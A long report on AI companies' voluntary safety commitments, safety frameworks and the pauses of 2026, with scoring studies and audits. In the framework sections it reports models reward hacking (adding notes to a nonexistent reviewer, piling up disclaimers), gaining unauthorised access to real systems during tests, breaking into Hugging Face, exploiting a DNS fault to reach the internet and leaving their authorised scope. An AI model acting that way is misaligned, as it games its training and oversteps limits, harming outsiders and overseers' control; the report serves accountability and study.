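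The last condition is that examiners should not depend on the company they examine for pay or promotion. The nuclear inspectors and NASA's analysts met this condition, but Boeing's certifiers did not. An AI company's internal safety team is in much the same position as Boeing's certifiers, since it may have to recommend delaying a product that its own managers want to sell. Boeing's certifiers at least had a legal duty to the FAA. Under a voluntary policy, a safety team has a duty only to the company, which can overrule the team or rewrite the policy.

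## The White House commitments of 2023 and what sixteen companies did about them

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House about the safety of their models. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. As with Responsible Care in its early years, nobody outside the companies was responsible for checking that they kept their commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) searched the sixteen companies' own publications for evidence that they had kept them.

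The table lists the commitments, the number of questions the study asked about each, and the companies' average score.

| Commitment | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test models for dangers before release, using staff and outside experts (red-teaming) | 3 | 35% |
| 2. Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| 3. Protect the weights of unreleased models | 3 | 23%, or 17% on another count |
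| 4. Reward outsiders who find and report faults | 2 | 34% |
| 5. Help people recognise AI-made sound and images | 4 | 92% |
| 6. Publish what models can do, where they fail and what they are suitable for | 7 | 64% |
| 7. Research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy | 4 | 55% |
| 8. Develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

The July commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4, so they did not cover a new model that only matched GPT-4. The September commitments covered any model more powerful than the best one the company had already made, so they also applied to new models from companies well behind the leaders.

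The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines* that the promises were to last only until regulations covered substantially the same issues. The firm also thought the promises might delay such regulations, because Congress would feel less urgency if companies were already complying.

Later in 2023, President Biden expanded on the commitments in an executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Wang and colleagues note that the commitments themselves were not undone. They had no legal force, so there was nothing to repeal, and the sixteen companies' promises formally still stand. But the administration that had said it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities" had left office.

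### Thirty questions for each company

Wang and colleagues divided the text of the commitments into 30 excerpts and turned each into a yes-or-no question about whether a company had published evidence of doing what the excerpt described. With 16 companies, this gave 480 scores. Two team members independently assessed every score, recording a source and a quotation for each, and the whole team discussed their disagreements. They counted only what the companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024, leaving out leaks and press reports. For questions about a particular model, they used the company's flagship.

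In the third commitment, the companies promised to protect their models' weights, because anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. They agreed to keep the weights in a secure environment, run a programme to detect insider threats, and limit access to people whose jobs require it.

| Company | Secure environment | Insider-threat programme | Limited access | Score |
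|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | 67% |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | 33% |
| Google | No | No | Yes | 33% |
| Ten others | No | No | No | 0% |
| Palantir | By default | By default | By default | 100% |

The scorers read the documents strictly. Anthropic described tools for managing access but did not specify that they restricted access to model weights, so it lost that point. Cohere limited access to its cloud infrastructure, which the scorers did not accept as a limit on access to the weights. Meta had announced plans to look for insider threats, but there was no evidence that it had started.

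The study's summary reports an average of 17% for this commitment and zeros for 11 companies, including Palantir. The detailed tables give Palantir full marks because it does not appear to develop frontier models, which leaves ten zeros and an average of 23%. Under either count, among the companies that had weights to protect, none published evidence of all three measures.

The sixteen companies averaged 53% across all eight commitments, or 256 of 480 points. OpenAI came first with 83.3% and Apple last with 13.3%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every danger named in the commitments. They were also the only companies to show that they shared unpublished information with the government, which they did by giving the US AI Safety Institute early access to new models. Every company earned the point for describing what its model could do, which companies also do to sell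 models, but none earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

### What the scores can and cannot support

A zero means that the team did not find enough published evidence. Salesforce had carried out 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got zero for internal red-teaming because it had not shown that they covered misuse, risks to society and national security. A company that had done no testing would have received the same score. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights. Wang and colleagues argue that at least one company disclosed each of the three security measures, so others could probably say more without helping thieves. IBM and Meta let anyone download the weights of their main models, so for those models the promise to protect weights matters only until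 release.

A point can also make a company look better than it is, because the team credited constructive steps even when the company's other conduct contradicted them. Meta earned a point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The scores for bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report faults, can be challenged more directly. OpenAI and Microsoft both received full marks, OpenAI on the basis of a 2023 document. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first signing, cites the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, who found that OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models. He also said that Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting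 a model to bypass its safeguards. He thought such programmes technically met the promise because it was so vague. The study can therefore show that a company has a bounty programme, but not whether the programme pays for reports of the most important faults.

Companies received some points by default, for promises that did not apply to them. Eight companies had no flagship model that produced sound or images, and each received four points for marking such output. Palantir also received three points for model weights, and Amazon received one because its model did not produce audio, which brings the total to 36. Leaving these points out lowers the overall average only slightly, from 53% to 50% (220 points out of 444), but the effect on individual companies can be large, as with Palantir, which received half of its 14 points by default.

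The wording of the commitments also left a lot to the scorers' judgment. The two initial scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%), which Wang and colleagues call substantial agreement. But two people who each said yes at random 53% of the time would agree on about half, so the scorers' agreement was roughly halfway between chance and perfect. Discussion settled the other 117 scores, but a different team might have settled some of them differently, so a gap of two or three points between companies means little.

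Larger gaps in the scores are more trustworthy. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Both had more than 15 months before the cut-off date, so Wang and colleagues doubt that extra time explains the difference and suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better. The gap is even wider between members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and the other companies. The forum's six members took the top six places and averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Membership itself earned two of the 30 points, but that accounts for at most 7 of the 34 percentage points between the groups. Inflection, the only July signatory outside the forum, scored 37%. It is only one small company, but its score fits the idea that the forum's members were already larger or more careful before they signed,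 and did not become so by signing early.

The study measures how far companies implemented the commitments, but it cannot show whether the commitments changed their conduct, because Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and only once. King and Lenox, by contrast, could compare members of Responsible Care with non-members over time. Some of the conduct credited in the study predates the commitments. Adobe and Microsoft, for instance, helped found C2PA, a standard for recording where a digital file came from, in 2021. Other conduct came later, such as the founding of the Frontier Model Forum by four of the signatories, but they might have done so anyway. MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024) draws on replies from six of the first seven signatories. It credits them with better red-teaming and watermarks, but with "no meaningful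 transparency or accountability". Rishi Bommasani, who later worked on the scoring study, reviewed the replies and could not tell whether the companies would have taken these measures without the commitments.

### Three recommendations

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, stating both the goal and what evidence would show that a company had met it. The 2023 commitments included red-teaming but set no standard for how much was enough. They also recommend tailoring commitments to each company or its place in the supply chain, as the White House did in its 2024 pledges on sexual images. It makes little sense to ask a firm that hardly develops models to secure its model weights.

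Their third recommendation is that commitments should allow the public to verify them. After six months, a company might publish a report on what it had done to keep each promise and, ideally, which of those actions it would not have taken otherwise. They praise Anthropic for a web page that already matches its actions to its commitments. Such reports would help, but each company would still be assessing itself. In one case from the study, Meta claimed to have kept its promise to share information by publishing documents about its models, while the scorers had counted only information that went beyond public disclosure.

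### Do image generators mark their images?

In the fifth commitment, the companies promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images, and tools for checking whether content came from their systems. Anyone can test part of this without relying on the companies' documents, by generating an image and looking for the mark.

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, checked 50 widely used image generators for watermarking. They picked the generators from Google results, Apple's App Store and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They requested at least two pictures from each: a neutral one of a PhD student and a deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. Then they examined the files, ran the publicly available detection tools and read the providers' documentation and code.

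They found a machine-readable mark in 19 of the 50 systems (38%), and five of these marked only some of their images. The most common method, used by 12 systems, was a note in the metadata, which is text stored in the file alongside the picture. Such a note is easy to delete, and social media platforms often strip it when somebody shares the image. Eight systems put an invisible watermark in the picture itself, and one of them, Google's Gemini, used both methods. Only four systems (8%) automatically added a visible label.

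These figures look much worse than the 92% in the scoring study, but most of the 50 providers had never signed the commitments. Eight of the ten companies that ran a service on their own model marked their images, compared with 11 of the other 40 systems. All five signatories with services in the sample (OpenAI, Google, Adobe, Stability AI and Microsoft) marked their images.

Six companies in the sample ran their own models without having signed the commitments. Four of them, including Midjourney and xAI, also marked their images, and a fifth, Craiyon, put a visible label on its pictures. Only the sixth, Leonardo.Ai, did neither, and a difference of one company is not evidence that signing changed what companies did.

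The study also found that watermarks get lost along the supply chain. Stability AI watermarked images from its own service, but the output of three versions of its Stable Diffusion model on Hugging Face had no watermark that the researchers could find. The promise covered only the signatories' own systems, so a company could keep it while other people used its model to produce unmarked images. The 38% figure may be slightly too low because some companies do not share the tool that would reveal their watermark.

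The largest companies seem to have improved their marking of AI-generated content since then. Google's engineers claim in *SynthID-Image* (2025) that the company puts its invisible watermark, SynthID, in all its AI-generated images. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID*, OpenAI has adopted the same watermark, which should survive screenshots and compression better than metadata does.

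But a mark helps the public only if platforms read it. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026) describes a March 2026 audit of social media platforms by Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled every image and video from OpenAI's models correctly. Instagram recognised some Meta AI images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed. Pinterest could read OpenAI's C2PA data but not Google's, partly because the two companies used different versions of the standard. No single signatory could have fixed these gaps just by keeping its own promise.

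A newer test covered the other half of the commitment, detection tools. In August 2026 Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reported on 13 companies, including five that had signed in 2023 (Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). The testers could find no dedicated public detector from seven of the 13. Of the other six companies' detectors, only one recognised all the images from its own company's generator. So at least four of the five signatories had either no detector that the testers could find or one that missed some of their own images. Wang and colleagues had given all five the point for detection tools, in Meta's case because it had mentioned building some.

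By then this promise had become a legal requirement in California and the EU. Since 2 August 2026 California has required large providers to offer a detector, and the EU's AI Act has required machine-readable marks, though it gave systems already on the market until 2 December, as *Watermarking* (2026) explains. Yet *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) points out that the European law does not require an independent audit of the marks. Unless regulators or researchers run their own tests, the public will again have to take the companies' word that the marks work.

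### Disclosure since 2023

The scoring study covers a single moment, so it cannot show whether companies have become more open. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose methods Wang and colleagues borrowed, has scored developers on 100 indicators in three editions since October 2023. The indicators cover the data and computing power behind a model, its risks, and how people use it after release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025.

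Part of this rise and fall comes from changes in method. In 2023 the team collected public information itself. In 2024 it asked companies to submit reports, and they disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. For 2025 the team rewrote many of the questions and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted reports that year, and the team compiled the other six itself. Companies that write their own reports tend to score higher.

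The newcomers cannot explain the whole decline, because scores also fell at companies that had taken part before. Between 2024 and 2025 Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. The new questions may account for the smaller losses, but they cannot explain why some companies stopped publishing facts they had published earlier. AI21 Labs, for example, gave figures for its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 and withheld them in 2025. Disclosure has probably declined since 2024, though by less than the 18-point drop in the average suggests.

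IBM scored highest in the 2025 index, with 95, and Midjourney and xAI tied for last with 14. IBM had scored only 53% on the White House commitments, with zero for red-teaming, while OpenAI, which scored highest on them, was below average in the index. The two studies measured different things a year apart, and a company can be very open about how it builds a model without having shown that it tests the model for dangers. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one.

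Companies disclosed the least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models and what results from that use. They published many safety tests, but often without enough detail for an outsider to repeat them. The lack of data on use is the greater obstacle to judging the 2023 commitments, because outsiders need that data to work out whether any of the promised measures reduced harm.

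## Company safety frameworks and what happened when their limits were reached

In the White House commitments of 2023, companies agreed to test their models for dangers, but the commitments didn't specify what to do if a test found one. Companies write safety frameworks to settle that in advance. The company names a dangerous capability, sets a threshold at which the danger becomes serious, tests its models against it, and promises to add safeguards or halt once a model reaches it. The decision is easier to make early because by the time a test result comes in, the company has spent a great deal on the model and wants to sell it.

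### From a dangerous capability to a halt

Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for handling germs. Models at higher levels needed tighter security and stronger safeguards against misuse, and Anthropic promised to pause training if it could not provide them in time. OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2023) called a "living document".

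The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas in which a model might help kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has two thresholds.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model gives people with basic training meaningful help in making a known threat | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat without human intervention |
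| Cybersecurity | The model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the search for useful flaws | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems by itself, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | The model helps as much as a good mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | The model fully automates AI research, or makes a generation of progress take a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

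A model that reaches High in biology or cybersecurity needs safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases it. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, since a thief, a staff member or the model itself could do harm before release. OpenAI had not yet worked out the safeguards for Critical models when it published this version, and for all three areas its instruction was to "halt further development" until it had.

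The decision goes through four stages:

1. Staff run automated tests on the model. They use a version that hardly ever refuses a request, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do.
2. A committee of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the results and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for deeper studies first, such as laboratory trials or tests by outsiders.
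3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a second report that lists each way the harm could come about, the safeguard against it and how well that safeguard works.
4. The group recommends releasing the model, adding safeguards or testing further. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

Every decision-maker in this process works for OpenAI or sits on its board. The company promises outside tests only where it thinks a release warrants them and they are feasible. Any employee can report a suspected violation or ask for a summary of the test results. OpenAI concedes that one round of tests gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use it.

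The second version of OpenAI's framework left out persuasion. OpenAI decided that the risk did not meet its definition of severe harm and chose to handle it through usage policies and misuse investigations. A model's power to influence voters or vulnerable users, however great, therefore cannot trigger a halt under the framework.

### The Seoul promise and the scores

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define which risks the company would consider intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level.

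*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published. Its 65 criteria, drawn from how older dangerous industries manage risk, covered identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing the whole process. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

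Almost none of the companies set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept, specified the capabilities at which they would pause development, or had a systematic way to look for risks they had not thought of. Nuclear engineers can debate whether a reactor's yearly chance of core damage is above or below 1 in 10,000. OpenAI's test, by contrast, is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, which is too vague for an outsider to show that the company has failed it.

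The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, grades companies more broadly. For the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, independent experts assessed eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or lower. The grades combine written policies with conduct, so they are weak evidence of whether a particular framework works, and the institute has its own position on how dangerous AI is. But Stelling and colleagues used a different method and also found that the best companies were far from good.

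A company can still change its commitments after receiving either score. Two months after Anthropic received the top grade, it removed the pledge for which its framework was best known.

### Promises under competitive pressure

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. It published a short report on 16 April and a fuller one at the end of that month. Google said that the March release was experimental and that the report would come with general availability, although the public could already use the model. That August, sixty British members of parliament accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise. The Seoul text calls for public transparency about how companies carry out their commitments, but it sets no deadline and does not define a release, so Google could publish the report after releasing the model and still claim to have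 kept its promise.

OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its own requirements in an area if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The Decoder noted that the new version of the framework appeared shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

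A reasonable argument for the clause is that strict rules at OpenAI prevent little if an equally capable model is available without them, because someone who wants to attack a power station will use whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards. The argument fails if OpenAI's model is better at the task, or if the rival fixes its safeguards after OpenAI has relaxed its own. The clause also ties OpenAI's minimum safeguards to those of the least careful developer, and safeguards "more protective" than very weak ones could still be weak. OpenAI has not invoked the clause in its announcements about its 2026 models, so nobody has yet seen how the company would apply it.

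Anthropic went further in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026 and dropped the promise to pause if safeguards fell behind. The company would no longer pause when it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning resembles the case against a general halt that Anthropic's chief executive makes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He also argues that a company leading the field has more power to pull others towards good practice.

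A small model shows what the industry loses when such a pledge goes. Suppose that two developers each gain 3 if both pause and 1 if neither does. A developer that carries on while the other pauses gains 2, and one that pauses alone gains nothing. If a company puts the chance that its rival will pause at p, then

value of pausing = 3p, and value of carrying on = 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p.

Pausing is the better choice only if p is above one half. A credible pledge by one company raises p for the other, which can be enough to make pausing the better choice. Once both reserve the right to continue, each has less reason to expect the other to stop. The numbers are only illustrative. If carrying on alone is worth 3 or more, pausing is never the better choice, whatever the rival promises, and only an outside authority could bring about a pause.

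Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise of regular disclosure. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy, and it publishes Risk Reports on its models. Since May 2025, Anthropic had released models with classifiers, programs that block help with biological weapons. Its August 2026 report admitted that these classifiers did not cover contractors' conversations until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Outsiders know about this gap because Anthropic disclosed it, which is some evidence that the new reports are useful. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, values these reports for revealing embarrassing facts, but doubts that a legal duty to write them could stop an unwilling company from gaming them.

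### OpenAI's first Critical model

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI had to apply its highest threshold for the first time, when it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released. The next day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. These included isolated test environments, restricted network access and extra protection for the model's weights. OpenAI also extended automated monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, a system that carries out a series of actions by itself.

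By 1 September OpenAI was sure. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, staff built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In a separate assessment, it built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a single file.

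OpenAI nevertheless judged that its safeguards were good enough for release. On its set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, up from 59% for Sol. That is a large improvement, but attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, ten attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59, or 59%.

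Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI had other safeguards behind the refusals, including classifiers and the power to act against accounts. It also limited the most advanced functions to a small group of testers. OpenAI warned that its safeguards might interrupt ordinary customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

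OpenAI's conduct fits the text of its framework only loosely. The framework called for a halt to development until the company had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI stopped the work that fell short of its new rules but let other work on Astra continue. It could argue that the new rules were the missing standard, so the duty to halt ended when it wrote them. But it adopted the rules when it needed them, and outsiders had no earlier standard to compare them with.

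OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) still described that update as future work and called for an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The 1 September announcement applied the 2025 thresholds and did not mention a new version.

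OpenAI did give up time and money. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions) on the latest models it meant to release, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. These figures come from OpenAI, and no outsider has published a check of them, but a company has little reason to invent delays that might worry its investors.

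### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic slowed down several times in 2026. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) does not attribute any of these decisions to a threshold in the company's safety framework. The earliest followed from what its own staff noticed in February while Claude Mythos Preview was being trained. The model was adding notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that had no reviewer, and piling up disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Both were signs of reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to earn the reward without doing the task properly. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy of the model.

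By spring, Anthropic staff were producing training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns its rewards, faster than they could check them. In April the company stopped all changes to the active environments for about a month. Reviewers flagged more than 10% of them for faults such as broken tasks or rewards a model could get by cheating, and allowed the flagged ones back only after repairs. Around the same time, the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused work on most new features.

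The summer pauses followed harm to outsiders. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. A contractor's test environment had mistakenly been open to the internet, although the models had been told it was closed. Anthropic then suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly suspended its own, and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Before restarting, it installed a classifier that blocks attempts to escape from a test, ends the task and alerts a person. Most training had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments stayed closed until staff could review them.

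To test whether faulty environments could produce such behaviour, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating, then put it in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI. The model broke out of its simulated confinement and attacked simulated companies. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. This result supports the decision to stop and repair environments, but it does not show how much the April freeze achieved, because Anthropic had no comparable model trained without the freeze.

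Anthropic's own checks also missed a great deal. According to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, the earliest of the three incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that its audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

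### Halts and delays since September

OpenAI's next halt was broader. On 20 September, a model in training used a fault in the settings of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models. The company described its new precautions on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary of that document by the Chinese technology site IT之家, the halt lasted 11 days, and a "Control Room" can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. In August, OpenAI's rules had given staff 30 minutes to decide whether the most serious kind of alarm was false before they were expected to pause the work.

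OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Reuters in late September. This is probably the clearest case of a company holding back a finished model because of its own safety tests. The problem was how the model behaved, whereas the framework's thresholds measure what a model is capable of. But the framework also counts obedience to instructions among the safeguards that can justify a release, so the committee may have relied on that provision.

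Anthropic said no accident prompted its latest delay. On 30 November, Amodei announced in an essay that the company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. A passage of the essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) gives the length of the delay as at least six weeks, from November to January. The main purposes were to protect the model weights better and to improve alignment, which means making the model behave as intended. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research that would make later models more capable. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that Amodei presents these steps as experiments,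 not permanent commitments.

Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how outsiders could know that the delay happened, since nobody had seen the original date and Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough to proceed. The company had also kept releasing products, including new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. But the post also mentions that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay on 26 October in the prospectus for its stock market listing. A false statement there carries legal risk under investor law, which gave outsiders a better reason to trust the claim than the safety framework did.

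On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI proposed that all leading developers should have to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each of a series of shared capability thresholds. As РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* explains, one aim is to avoid putting cautious companies at a commercial disadvantage. Developers would first have to prove that they can monitor their models' behaviour well enough. The proposal keeps the basic design of a safety framework, but companies would no longer set their own thresholds.

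### Did the frameworks cause the restraint?

The reasons that the companies gave, or that the press reported, differ from one decision to the next.

| Decision in 2026 | Reason | Framework threshold cited |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic discards three days of training (February) | Staff saw reward hacking | None |
| Anthropic freezes training environments (April) | Faults outpaced checks | None |
| OpenAI pauses training for two weeks (summer) | Hugging Face break-in; evidence about Astra | Critical, as one of two reasons |
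| OpenAI restricts work on Astra (August) | Possible Critical capability | Critical |
| Anthropic pauses tests and training environments (summer) | Unauthorised access to outside systems | None |
| OpenAI halts training and tests (September) | Model bypassed network controls | None |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Model left its authorised scope in tests | None reported |
| Anthropic delays pretraining (November) | Higher standard for security and alignment | None |

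OpenAI's account of the summer separates the effects of the break-in and the framework better than the table does. First, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI immediately stopped its research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, more than a week before it reached its conclusion about Astra. Its new monitoring rules for training and tests with tools then covered every model at least as capable as Sol, which OpenAI had rated only High. The Critical threshold cannot explain those rules, because they applied to models below it. After 7 August, OpenAI added one requirement for Astra alone, to monitor every use of the model with tools. That requirement and the restrictions on Astra's release are the best evidence that the framework changed OpenAI's conduct.

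Even this evidence is open to doubt. Staff who had just watched a model take over a computer through its browser might have demanded the same precautions without any framework. But they already had tests, a committee to interpret the results, and a public definition that made it awkward to call Astra merely High. Without these, the argument over whether the results mattered could have lasted until after the release.

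Public pressure probably did more to bring out information than to start the pauses. Anthropic's measures in February and April came before the summer's scandals, while OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted the search that uncovered Anthropic's incidents. Pressure from employees also grew over the summer, when many Anthropic staff and some senior leaders signed a letter calling for coordination on the pace of development. By November Amodei was writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as "a complete solution".

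The thresholds also had a flaw that would have remained even if the companies had applied them in good faith. OpenAI reserved its strictest rules on development for Critical models, but it had not rated any model Critical when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Its monitoring at the time focused on internal use and the main training runs, and did not cover every test in which a model had tools. Anthropic's models also reached outside systems during tests. Both companies relied on such tests to find out whether a model was dangerous, and had paid less attention to the harm a model could do during them.

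## The 2024 elections accord and the use of AI to sway voters

OpenAI's safety framework leaves out persuasion, and none of the halts of 2026 concerned AI's influence on voters. The industry's main promise on that subject is an accord on deceptive AI content in elections, which twenty companies signed on 16 February 2024 at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on international security. The number of signatories later rose to 27. More than four billion people in over 40 countries could vote in 2024.

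The law firm Baker McKenzie's note on the signing, *Global*, lists the accord's first twenty signatories. They included developers such as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Stability AI, the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs, and social media platforms such as TikTok and X. The image-generation company Midjourney was not among them.

### Eight promises for one year

*A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (Munich Security Conference, 2024) commits the companies to eight steps "through 2024". Almost every step leaves them considerable discretion.

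| Promise | Room it leaves |
|---|---|
| 1. Develop technology to identify AI-made content or certify where content came from | Companies work "toward" marking realistic content, "as appropriate" |
| 2. Assess their models for election risks | No method or standard |
| 3. Seek to detect deceptive content on their platforms | The methods are only suggestions |
| 4. Seek to address the content they detect | Each company decides what is appropriate |
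| 5. Share good practice with other companies | They need only explore ways to share tools |
| 6. Be open with the public about how they address such content | Publishing a policy is enough |
| 7. Continue to talk to civil society groups and experts | Many already did |
| 8. Support public awareness | Almost any education campaign qualifies |

The accord covers convincing audio, video and images that fake the appearance, voice or actions of candidates, election officials and other key figures, or that mislead voters about when, where and how to vote. A fake photograph of discarded ballots that shows none of these people arguably fits neither category. The accord does not cover text, so it does not apply to a chatbot that argues for a candidate in writing or to mass-produced AI posts. The accord also excludes models meant mainly for research or for sale to other businesses.

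The accord did not require companies to report to anyone on what they had done, and it gave outsiders no right to check. It also set no measures of progress.

### What the companies reported

A year later the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tried to find out whether the companies had kept their commitments. *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) draws on three occasions when the 27 signatories could describe their progress. Senator Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to them in May 2024. The accord's website published updates in September. In December the Brennan Center asked all 27 whether they had anything to add.

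About 23 companies (85%) gave the senator some information. Only 12 replied to the Brennan Center, and fewer than half sent an update to the accord's website. ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok were the only companies to respond all three times. The senator may have received more replies than the Brennan Center because he can call hearings, but he also asked before the American election, when the subject was more pressing.

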